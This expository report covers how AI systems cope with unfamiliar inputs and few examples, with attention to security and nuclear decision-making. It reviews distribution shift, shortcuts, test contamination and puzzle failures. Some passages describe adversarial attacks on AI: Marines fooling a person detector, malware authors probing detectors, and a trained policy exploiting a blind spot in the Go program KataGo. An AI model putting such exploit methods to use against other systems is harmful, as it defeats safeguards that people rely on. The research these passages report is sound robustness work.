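# How AI systems handle unfamiliar inputs and learn from few examples, compared with humans, and what this means for security decisions

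## What makes an input unfamiliar, and how learning efficiency is measured

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) comes from machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from a large number of examples and applies them to new cases. This works well when the new cases resemble the examples. Researchers have long asked what happens when they do not, and how much experience a program needs before it can handle something new. These questions matter most where an error cannot be undone, as in much of the work of armed forces and intelligence services, including missile warning, choosing targets, defending networks and advising leaders in a crisis.

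In January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) hosted a debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the system of sensors, links and procedures through which a president learns of an attack and orders a response. Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty" and "effectively blind" outside their training data, while humans respond flexibly to new conditions (CSIS, *PONI Live Debate*, 2025). He argued that nobody has data on nuclear war to train a system with. Such a system might therefore look reliable in peacetime, win its operators' trust and then fail in the crisis it was meant for.

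His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, agreed that the data do not exist but still favoured using AI across nearly the whole system. She wanted it mainly to sort sensor data and calculate flight paths faster, so that a president has more of the 25 to 30 minutes that an incoming missile allows. Neither speaker wanted a machine to decide on a launch, according to Breaking Defense's report on the debate, *ChatNC3*.

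Scharre's claim combines a statement about machines, a statement about people and a prediction about crises, and any of these could be true without the others. It also covers all "AI systems", from driving software to chatbots, and it dates from January 2025. Testing it requires defining some terms first.

### How a system learns from examples

To train a program that sorts computer files into harmless and malicious ones, developers collect files whose status they know. The program contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine its guess for each file. A training procedure compares the guesses with the right answers, computes an average error and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this many times.

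The developers want a low error on all the files the program will ever meet, but they do not have those files. So they minimise the error on the examples and hope that it will also be low on future files. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains this substitution and the usual assumption behind it, that future cases come from the same source as the examples.

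The training distribution is the range of situations the training examples came from, together with how often each occurs. Frequency matters because a type of file that makes up one example in a million adds almost nothing to the average error, so training does little to reduce errors on it. An out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, input is one that is very rare in the training distribution or absent from it, so some inputs are more unfamiliar than others.

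### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, distinguishes three kinds: a change in the inputs, a change in how often each outcome occurs, and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when different inputs turn up but the right answer for any given input stays the same. A test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is a well-known security example. After DARPA's team had spent six days training a robot to detect people, with Marines as its subjects, eight Marines tried to reach it unnoticed. According to Business Insider, two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and another walked behind fir branches. Hauptman (2023) writes in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding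 in a Cardboard Box* that the Marines found ways past the detector within a day. A somersaulting Marine is still a person, so the correct label had not changed. Both accounts draw on a book by Paul Scharre and concern one older system, so the story illustrates covariate shift but is weak evidence of how often detectors fail today.

Developers can sometimes correct for covariate shift by retraining with weighted examples. Each example's weight is the probability of such an input in use divided by its probability in training. Dive into Deep Learning explains that this method fails for inputs that had zero probability in training, because the weight becomes infinite and there is no example to apply it to. If the six days of training included no somersaults, reweighting that footage would not have helped.

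Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a ministry's mail filter flags 99% of phishing messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a quiet month, one message in 1,000 is phishing, and only about 9% of the alarms are real. During a hostile campaign, the share rises to one in ten, with messages of the same kind as before, and about 92% of the alarms are real. The filter has not changed, but staff who learned in the quiet month to dismiss its alarms would now be wrong about nine times out of ten.

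This shift is the easiest to repair, because the new frequency can be calculated from the alarm rate without labeling any new messages. If p is the share of mail that is phishing, the filter flags a fraction 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) of all mail. An observed alarm rate of 10.8% therefore gives p = (0.108 − 0.01) / 0.98, or 10%. The calculation holds only if the messages in each category still look the same as before and no new category has appeared, and an attacker with a new method violates both conditions.

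In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. Malware detection has this problem constantly because attackers cause it. According to *ADAPT*, they disguise their code, compress it into new forms and invent new methods. Earlier research cited in *Trident* (2026) found that malware authors often submit early versions of their products to public detection tools, which presumably shows them what still gets detected. A feature that once marked a file as malicious may then become common in harmless files, or the reverse, which leaves the detector relying on outdated cues. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) tests for this by recording whether each telling feature points towards malware or harmless software in the training set, then checking whether it still points the same way in later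 batches.

Inspecting the inputs can't reveal concept shift if they look the same as before and only the right answers have changed. Someone has to find out the new answers. Malware analysts label fresh samples at intervals and retrain the detector, which *Trident* describes as effective but slow and expensive. These analysts have a steady supply of new attacks to label, but officers who watch for a nuclear attack do not.

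Real cases mix the three kinds. For example, a new disguise changes both what files look like and what their features mean. Security researchers often call all of this "concept drift", as *ADAPT* does.

### Why the share of unfamiliar inputs matters

How much a shift hurts depends on how often the unfamiliar inputs arrive. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying shifts, treat both training and use as mixtures of domains, such as hospitals, regions or periods, each with its own weight. Accuracy in use is then the average of the accuracies in the separate domains, weighted by how often each occurs. With only two domains, familiar and unfamiliar, and q for the share of unfamiliar inputs, this becomes:

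overall accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on familiar inputs + q × accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

Take a system that is right on 99% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If q is 5%, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97.05%. If q is 50%, it is 79.5%. The system is identical in both cases. Set beside it a second invented system, a little worse on familiar inputs and much better on unfamiliar ones:

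| Share of unfamiliar inputs (q) | System A: 99% familiar, 60% unfamiliar | System B: 97% familiar, 90% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 97% |
| 5% | 97.05% | 96.65% |
| 50% | 79.5% | 93.5% |

A buyer who tests both systems on ordinary days will choose A, which is the wrong choice if q exceeds 6.25%. In practice, accuracy can differ greatly between domains. In one WILDS example, a model that identified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. That model is now outdated, but the arithmetic still applies.

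The formula simplifies a good deal. It sorts inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, when familiarity is a matter of degree. It counts every error the same, even though a missed missile and a false alarm are not equally bad. It also holds the 60% fixed, although unfamiliar inputs may be stranger in a crisis than in an ordinary week.

Scharre argued, in effect, that a crisis raises q. He contrasted nuclear decisions with an aircraft's autopilot. Engineers can test an autopilot beforehand because pilots take off and land in war much as they do in peace, but the information used in a nuclear decision might be different in a crisis. His argument is plausible because states in a crisis move forces in ways they otherwise avoid, and an opponent may try to produce misleading inputs, as the Marines did and as malware authors do every day.

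But q depends on the task as well as the moment, which gives some support to Mineiro's narrower proposal. A missile obeys the same physics in wartime, and states test missiles in peacetime, so the inputs in a crisis may be fairly familiar to a program that only computes flight paths. They probably would not be to a program that infers an adversary's intentions from troop movements and messages. Nobody can measure in advance how large q would be in a nuclear war because, as Scharre pointed out, there is no record to sample from.

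### Three quantities behind "sample efficiency"

If unfamiliar inputs are bound to arrive, it matters how fast a system can learn from them. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People use the term for at least three different quantities:

- The data used in pretraining, the first and largest training stage of a language model, on a very large body of text and other data. The unit is words, or fragments of words, and for current models the count runs into the trillions.
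- The examples needed for one new task, once pretraining is over. A user can put a few worked examples into the model's current input, and the model adapts to them without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.
- The actions needed in a new environment, where nobody supplies examples and the learner has to try things and watch what happens. The interactive test ARC-AGI-3 counts these.

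Arguments about AI and human learning often confuse the total amount of data a learner has consumed with the number of examples it needs for a new task. A language model can consume far more text than any child hears and still pick up an unfamiliar file format from two examples. The two quantities are connected because pretraining supplies the model's prior, meaning what a learner already knows or assumes before it meets a task. The model may need only two examples because it has already seen a thousand similar formats.

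These three quantities have different consequences for security work. The amount of pretraining data determines whether anyone can build the system in a field with few records. The number of examples per task determines how soon a network's defenders can recognise a new family of malware after catching the first specimens. The number of actions matters wherever trying something out can do harm. A program that needs 200 attempts to learn how a game works loses only some time, but no government could test a nuclear-armed opponent's reaction to an alert that many times.

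### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, built on this idea in a 2019 paper, "On the Measure of Intelligence". He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, using four concepts. Scope is the range of tasks considered. Generalisation difficulty is how much those tasks differ from what the learner has prepared for. Priors are the knowledge the learner starts with, and experience is what it has gone through since. If two learners reach the same skill over the same range of tasks, the more intelligent one started with less built-in knowledge and needed less experience. A learner is also rated as more intelligent the less its preparation resembled the tasks.

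Skill alone is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it at a fixed task with enough practice data, as they did with the board game Go. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), two speakers question this definition. One doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in gaining skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The other had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process.

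A security official can leave that dispute open. On familiar inputs, skill learned from a billion examples is as good as any other. Efficiency starts to matter as q rises, because the system runs out of relevant practice and has to rely on what the situation provides.

### Unfamiliar to whom?

An outsider could in principle have gone through the six days of footage for the Marines' robot and listed what was missing, but nobody can do this with trillions of words of training text. Developers seldom publish the full collection, and even with access, a search for exact copies would miss paraphrases, translations and problems with the same structure under different names. In later training stages, a developer can also have a model generate millions of practice problems of some type, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones, until a supposedly novel test falls well inside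 the training distribution.

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, believes that this happened, by accident or by design, to its own earlier puzzle tests, which present coloured grids as arrays of numbers. It cites a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt did not name the test or explain which number stands for which colour, yet the model's written reasoning used the correct colours. That is good evidence that such puzzles were well represented in its training, but it does not establish that the training data included the particular puzzles in the run. Contamination tests address that question by checking the training data for test questions or close copies of them.

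This complicates Scharre's remark about missing data. The remark fits a detector that needs labelled recordings of real attacks, because there are none. But a language model's training text almost certainly includes histories of the Cuban missile crisis, memoirs, treaties, war-game reports and novels. It is hard to say whether that makes a real crisis familiar, because the text describes crises after the fact, with the outcome known, while an adviser in a real one would receive fragmentary reports whose meaning nobody has yet settled. Whether his "can't adapt" is accurate also depends on when the claim is made. The same foundation, which is sceptical of current models, granted in April 2026 that the best reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can adapt to tasks further from their training, though it held that they still need extensive knowledge of the field.

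The claim about human flexibility needs as much care. Scharre's example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be false. According to Scharre, Petrov knew that a surprise attack should involve far more than five missiles, and that the satellite warning system was new and might malfunction. The alarm was novel, but he already had excellent background knowledge for judging it. The comparison with AI would be different if the human were a passer-by without that knowledge, or an officer with an hour to spare and a telephone line to the radar stations.

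A claim that humans do better means little unless its author states who the humans were, what they already knew and what tools they had. How the scores are combined also matters. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of its ARC-AGI-3 environments, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who tried each one completed it, on first sight and without special training. This shows that some people can solve each environment, but not that a typical person can solve them all. A commander deciding whether to trust the duty officer or the machine needs to know how typical people perform, or preferably how typical duty officers do.

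## Known tasks under changed conditions

Scharre's claim that AI systems are blind outside their training data is easiest to test when the task stays the same and only the conditions change. Researchers can, for example, show a system a chair from above, or change the numbers in a word problem without changing the steps needed to solve it. They have made such changes to photographs, mathematics problems, puzzles and board games, and the resulting drop in performance varies widely.

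### How a shortcut forms and fails

Training keeps any feature that lowers the average error, even if it is unrelated to what the developers wanted the model to learn. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the training examples without being part of what makes the answer right.

A model can learn to recognise chairs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories that was for years the standard test of image recognition. The chairs in ImageNet mostly stand upright in typical rooms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the chair photographs show a floor and a table in the background, while only 5% of the other photographs do. This background then multiplies the odds that a photograph shows a chair by 95/5, or 19. Suppose also that the upright outline of a chair multiplies the odds by 20. If the odds start even and the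 two cues are independent, a photograph with both has odds of 380 to 1. The model then assigns a 99.7% probability that the photograph shows a chair, although nothing in its training distinguishes the cue that is part of the chair from the one that is part of the background.

The developers then test the model on photographs they held back. These come from the same source and show the same sort of rooms, so the shortcut works and the score is high.

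Now someone lays the chair on its side on a bed. The missing floor and table divide the odds of a chair by 19. Because the outline is in an unfamiliar orientation, it only doubles them. The odds are now 2 to 19, a probability of about 10%, so the model picks another label. This is covariate shift, since the right answer is still "chair".

Real datasets contain shortcuts of this kind. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) cites earlier findings that popular image collections are so biased that a network can often identify an object after it has been removed from the picture. The detector that the somersaulting Marines evaded may have relied on a similar shortcut, such as the upright posture of a walking person, but no published account establishes that.

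### The same objects, photographed again

Even a very small change in conditions lowered the accuracy of image models from the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a second ImageNet test that matched the first as closely as possible. They drew 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, hired workers on the same crowdsourcing platform and gave them the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

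The team considered three explanations for the drop. Chance in sampling was too small a factor, because it moves a score by only about one point on a test of 10,000 photographs. Years of tuning models to the old test also seemed an unlikely cause, because the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should then have gained least on the new test, and they gained most. The remaining explanation was a difference between the two sets of photographs. When the team kept only the easiest of its candidate images, the models recovered their original scores almost exactly. A slight difference in how people had selected the pictures apparently lowered scores by about as much as five years of progress in the field had raised them.

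*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested models on photographs designed to remove the shortcuts. Paid workers photographed household objects in their own homes, following randomly chosen instructions about the background, the object's rotation and the camera angle. Most objects in the resulting 50,000 photographs were centred and unobstructed, which should have made them easy to recognise. But leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45% lower on these photographs than on ImageNet.

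Part of that drop came from clutter in the images. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, objected that Barbu's team had shown scenes with several objects to models built to name only one. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions*, much of the drop disappeared when a researcher cut out the object and showed it alone. This makes the headline figure weaker evidence against the models, but the failure still matters because clutter is normal in homes and most other places where people would want to use image recognition.

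### How predictable the drop is

The losses followed a pattern. In the work of Recht and colleagues, a model's accuracy on the new photographs was close to a linear function of its accuracy on the old ones:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

A model that scores 70% on the old test should score 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% should score 68.6%. Progress on the old test therefore carried over, with each 10-point gain corresponding to a gain of about 11 points on the new test.

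In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general this is by training more than 3,000 models of many designs and running over 100,000 evaluations. For many kinds of change, the accuracies fell close to a straight line after rescaling. On satellite images from later years, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation among 162 models. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of the same kind of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

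The line does not always hold, so the model that performs better under ordinary conditions may not be the better choice for a ministry under unusual ones. For models that learned to identify animals from automatic wildlife cameras without earlier training on other images, the line accounted for only 54% of the variation in scores at new camera sites. The worst case was a medical test in which models looked for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Models that all scored 95% on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one.

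Relying on the line also poses a practical problem, because drawing it requires testing many models on labelled examples from the changed conditions. Satellite analysts can collect such examples every year, but none exist for a kind of crisis that has never happened. Nobody would know whether the models lie on a line in that case, or how steep it is.

The line did give researchers a way to recognise real improvement. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) proposed comparing a model with what the line predicts for it. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) writes this "effective robustness" as

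ρ = accuracy under the shift − β(accuracy on familiar inputs)

where β is the prediction from ordinary models. With the formula of Recht's team as β, a model that scores 80% on the old photographs and 75% on the new ones has an effective robustness of 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points. In 2020 hardly any model managed a clearly positive value together with a real gain in accuracy under the shift.

### What CLIP changed

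CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned from images paired with text rather than from ImageNet's labels. It can classify ImageNet's photographs without having trained on them, by comparing each picture with the written names of the categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that this approach reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted versions of it by up to 75%.

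CLIP differed from earlier models in its training method, its use of language and its data, so it was at first unclear which of these made it robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* later traced the robustness to the training distribution, and *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that models of this type were robust after training on any of several large web collections. Models of the same type trained on ImageNet's own pictures with captions were not robust.

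CLIP may have done better because fewer of the photographs were unfamiliar to it, rather than because it handles unfamiliar photographs better. A training set collected from across the web contains chairs on beds, sketches of chairs and chairs seen from above. Users still benefit from the improvement, but it gives little assurance about how CLIP will handle inputs that the web does not contain.

Specialisation can also undo some of the gain. The gain almost disappeared when OpenAI's researchers fully adapted CLIP to ImageNet's labels, though *Interpreting CLIP* finds that adapted models keep a significant part of it. An agency that buys a broad model and trains it further on its own narrow archive should therefore test it again under changed conditions, because the model may have become less reliable there even as its score on the archive rose.

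### People looking at the same images

The results above don't show that people do better. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared people and models directly in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 90 people in a darkened room on 17 kinds of altered image, including silhouettes, sketches, blurred or noisy images, and photographs repainted in an artist's style. For each image, people chose from 16 categories, such as dog, chair and aeroplane. The team ran 52 models on the same images.

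By 2021 the best models matched or beat the human observers on most of the 17 sets. The largest improvement came from training on more images. But training models to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes made them more sensitive to ordinary image damage, and turning the picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

The human scores come from tests in which each image appeared for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing. The researchers chose this to compare a person's first glance with models that process an image in a single pass. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well an analyst would do with ten minutes to study a picture. A test can also be biased against the networks. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), researchers picked half of the images because one particular network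 had failed on them, so they reported the other half separately.

The finding with the most practical value concerns which images people and models got wrong. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on most images whatever they do, so Geirhos's team measured how far agreement exceeds chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

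If two observers are each 95% accurate, they would agree by chance (both right or both wrong) on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of images. If they err on exactly the same images, they agree on 100% and the measure is 1. If they never err on the same image, they agree on 90% and the measure is slightly below zero.

Most of the models made similar errors, even when their designs and training methods differed, while people made different ones. Shared errors make a second opinion less useful. If two observers are each wrong on 5% of images and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25%. If their errors coincide, both are wrong on the full 5%, and their agreement looks like confirmation. On this evidence, a human checker adds more protection than a second model of the same general kind, although the models of 2021 are long out of date and the example's assumption of independent errors is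 an idealisation.

### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Most of today's leading image systems are vision-language models, which accept pictures and text together and answer in text. They were trained on so many photographs that they are unlikely to misidentify a chair on a bed. They can still fail when a picture contradicts something they learned very well.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested whether five models could count the legs in edited pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. The models were right 2.12% of the time on average, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was never right. Gemini was right about 2% of the time on altered logos and about 10% of the time on flags with the wrong number of stars or stripes. The researchers conclude that the models answered mostly from memory instead of inspecting the picture.

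This is a more sophisticated shortcut than the floor and table. "Birds have two legs" is true, and it gives the right count in nearly every picture. It fails only when the picture shows an exception, and an exception is often the reason for asking. An imagery analyst counting vehicles at a site that normally holds four needs the number in the image, because the analyst already knows the usual number.

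Newer models have improved on tests built around such weaknesses. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which tests known blind spots of these systems, GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both newer models still got a substantial share of the items wrong. The 2025 result may therefore no longer describe current systems, but models trained on more pictures are still unreliable on unusual ones.

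### When the test is already familiar

Researchers who test reasoning have to deal with contamination, which Recht's team could largely rule out in its work with pictures. Contamination makes a model look as if it can solve new problems when it is repeating answers to old ones.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish the leak of test questions into training data from task contamination, in which a model has seen so many questions of the same type that a new one requires little reasoning. They suggest that a model that has seen three school maths problems of one type may have to work out the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 can complete the next by following a familiar pattern.

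In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how test questions in the training data affect a model's score. They trained a series of small language models on ordinary text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to near the maximum.

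The team then changed only the wording of the problems in one version and only the numbers in another. Either change returned the models' scores to what they would have been without contamination, 0.04% or lower. The models had memorised solutions and learned no mathematics that carried over to the altered problems.

These models were small, with at most 344 million weights, and could solve almost none of the problems without memorising the answers, so their correct answers could be attributed to memorisation. A large model may have memorised a test and also be able to do the mathematics. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the two. One of its examples is a problem about a stack of six books that is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so the books average 160 pages each. In the altered copy, five books make a stack 15 inches thick, with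 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. The steps are the same, but a memorised answer of 160 is now wrong.

They first tried a model called Qwen2.5-Math on problems that its developers had confirmed were in its training data. When the model could write out its reasoning, altering the problems did no harm: it solved 95.8% of the originals and 96.2% of the altered copies. The team then made it give the answer at once. This table shows the results on problems from MATH, together with those on GSM1K, a set published too late for the model to have trained on it:

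| Problems, answered without written reasoning | Original | Reworded, same numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (in the training data) | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| GSM1K (not in the training data) | 23.3% | not reported | 22.2% |

The 18-point gap on MATH comes from memorization, and there is almost no gap on the clean set. Rewording alone removed only a third of the gap, whereas it removed the whole gap in Schaeffer's small models. A tester who only paraphrases old questions may therefore miss contamination in a larger model.

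A model that has memorised a test may still be able to do the task. This model handled the altered problems well once it could write down its steps. Contamination makes the original score worthless as evidence of ability, so evaluators need to collect better evidence.

For commercial models, whose training data are secret, Lan's team converts the gap into a confidence score. They first calculate p, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. For p below about 0.37, the most that this result could favour contamination over no contamination is B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), and the score is B / (B + 1). When p = 0.01, B is about 8 and the score is about 0.89. With no evidence, the score is 0.5. Because B is an upper limit and the formula assumes even odds at the start, the score gives the strongest case for contamination rather than its probability. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored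 above 0.85 on two well-known mathematics tests, while the later GPT-5.1 stayed near 0.5. The researchers say they cannot tell why and make no claim about what GPT-5.1 was trained on.

### Altered problems and what they show

Altered copies were well known as a test of reasoning before anyone used them this way to detect memory. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned school word problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Scores varied between versions that differed only in these details. Adding one sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered performance by up to 65%. Such a sentence is a good example of a changed condition, because nearly every number in a school problem is needed, and a learner can do well in school by using them all.

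Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested models on 11 tasks with unusual rules, such as adding numbers in base 9 or working in a version of the programming language Python that counts positions from one instead of zero. The models of the time usually did better than chance but consistently worse than under the normal rules. Someone who knew addition only as a base-10 procedure would show the same pattern, but many people would show it too. Adults who have never used base 9 are slow and make mistakes, though most could check their answers with pencil and paper if given time.

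Both studies are now dated. The 96.2% on renumbered problems in Lan's experiment came from a model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. It suggests that new numbers in school mathematics no longer cause much trouble for a model that writes out its steps. It does not settle how current models respond to misleading additions or changed rules. Misleading additions matter more for security work, because reports in a crisis are full of details that sound relevant, and an opponent may have planted some of them.

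### Long puzzles and the dispute over collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, started a louder argument. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles that a program could make steadily longer, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved the short versions, but beyond a certain length their accuracy fell to zero. The researchers interpreted this as a limit on the models' ability to reason.

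Critics replied that the test had not measured what it was meant to. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. At about 12 tokens (word fragments) per move, the answer alone would take about 390,000 tokens, more than the models could produce. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat with three seats. A model that declined to solve one of these puzzles received the same score as a model that failed.

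*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that meets both objections. A program generates new puzzles on demand from a space so large that a model is very unlikely to have seen any particular one. A solver then confirms that each puzzle can be solved and finds every correct solution. The program leaves out puzzles whose solutions would exceed the model's output limit. The researchers tested 101 models.

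The drop remained under these fairer conditions. Most of the openly available models handled Towers of Hanoi with three to five disks but failed completely from six disks on, although six disks need only 63 moves, or roughly 750 tokens. Models that solved 80 to 90% of four-by-four Sudoku grids solved fewer than 10% of the usual nine-by-nine ones. Output limits and unsolvable puzzles were valid criticisms of the first test, but they do not explain the whole drop.

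The cause of the collapse is less clear. Srivastava's team thinks that the models lack a systematic way to keep track of a changing situation and to back out of wrong turns. But a small, constant error rate can also look like a sudden collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99% of the time and cannot recover from an error. It will complete 31 moves 73% of the time, 127 moves 28% of the time and 255 moves 8% of the time. The team's analysis of seven-disk puzzles partly fits this explanation, since ordinary models went wrong at around move 23 of 127 and reasoning models at around move 89. However, if a model does well at five disks, a constant error rate would not reduce its success to zero at six, so such errors can't be the only cause.

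Greater length sometimes helped. On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, the score of one open model from OpenAI rose from 78% to 90% as the words became longer, probably because longer words give more clues.

Tools change the result considerably. In an evaluation that included the use of tools such as code, GPT-5 scored 71.7% on the hardest group of puzzles, against 56.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 17%, and that of its smallest version by 44%. Whether this counts for or against the models depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers studying what a model can do unaided should remove the tools. An agency choosing a system should test it with the tools it will have, as it would let its own staff use a computer. The agency should also check whether those tools will be available when needed, because they may not be during an attack on its network.

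Srivastava and colleagues report that models scoring over 90% on a standard school mathematics test reach only about 50% on freshly generated tasks, and they blame inflated scores on the old test. That conclusion goes further than their data, because the comparison uses the hardest puzzles, which are much more difficult than school mathematics. A fair estimate of inflation needs altered copies of equal difficulty, which Lan's team made.

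These puzzles are also poor examples of unfamiliar problems. Textbooks have explained the Tower of Hanoi for generations, and the method appears many times in the training data of any large language model. The failures show that a model may not carry out even a widely documented procedure reliably when the task is longer than usual. This is a useful warning for anyone who would give a model a long checklist, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a situation with no known procedure.

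### Go and the worst case

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the changes in advance, whereas an opponent looks for the change that does the most damage. The clearest results on the effect of such opponents come from the board game Go, in which programs have beaten the best human players since 2016.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. It won by steering the game into an unusual type of position that KataGo misjudged, and KataGo then made blunders that a moderately good human player would avoid. The program itself played poorly enough that amateurs could beat it.

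People could learn the method too. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. The method also worked against other superhuman programs, so the weakness was not limited to one program.

The obvious fix is to add the unusual positions to the training data. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this approach, as well as repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different network design. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one. The programs seem to have learned to recognise particular examples of the trap but not the pattern they share. Go is a favourable case for the defender because the rules are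 fixed, the board is fully visible and practice games are unlimited.

The scores make the comparison with people look more one-sided than it is. The attacking program practised against a copy of KataGo that never changed, over far more games than any human would play. Nobody has searched as intensively for one person's weaknesses, and such a search might well find some. But a person who loses to the same trick several times will usually notice and try something else, while KataGo would keep losing to it unless its developers retrained it.

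The arithmetic behind the Go results applies to any system with a good average. If a system is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs, and some group of inputs makes up a fraction q of them, then the errors within the group cannot exceed the errors overall. The error rate within the group is therefore at most e/q. For a system that is right 99% of the time, e is 1%:

| Share of inputs in the group (q) | Highest possible error rate within the group |
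|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

A system can be 99% accurate and still fail on every input of a type that makes up 1% of the total. In ordinary use this does little harm, because such inputs are rare. But an opponent who discovers the type can send only those inputs, which raises the error rate from 1% to 100% even though the system hasn't changed. This is roughly what happened to KataGo, whose excellent record came from games in which nobody was looking for positions it handled badly.

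## Inferring a rule from a few examples

KataGo's developers could generate as many examples of its losing positions as they liked, but a defender who meets a new kind of attack may have only two or three examples from which to predict what the next one will look like. Large language models can attempt this without retraining, through in-context learning.

### What changes inside the model

Suppose the input reads "chien: dog; chat: cat; poisson: fish; chat:". The model splits it into tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers, its activations. Successive layers recalculate these numbers, using a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier positions into later ones. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) traced the steps in a tiny transformer, the type of network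 behind today's language models, trained on a task of this form. The first layer copies information about each item into the position of its label, so the numbers for "cat" now also record that "chat" came before it. At the final "chat", the second layer finds the position with a matching record and copies its label, "cat".

A network's weights don't change when it infers a rule from examples in its prompt, and its ability to do this comes from earlier training. According to *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025), a network that practises on a large and varied set of tasks also learns how to pick up new tasks from examples, though much about how it does this in detail is still unknown.

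Fine-tuning instead changes a trained model's weights by training it further on new examples, usually many more of them. The changes last, but they can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

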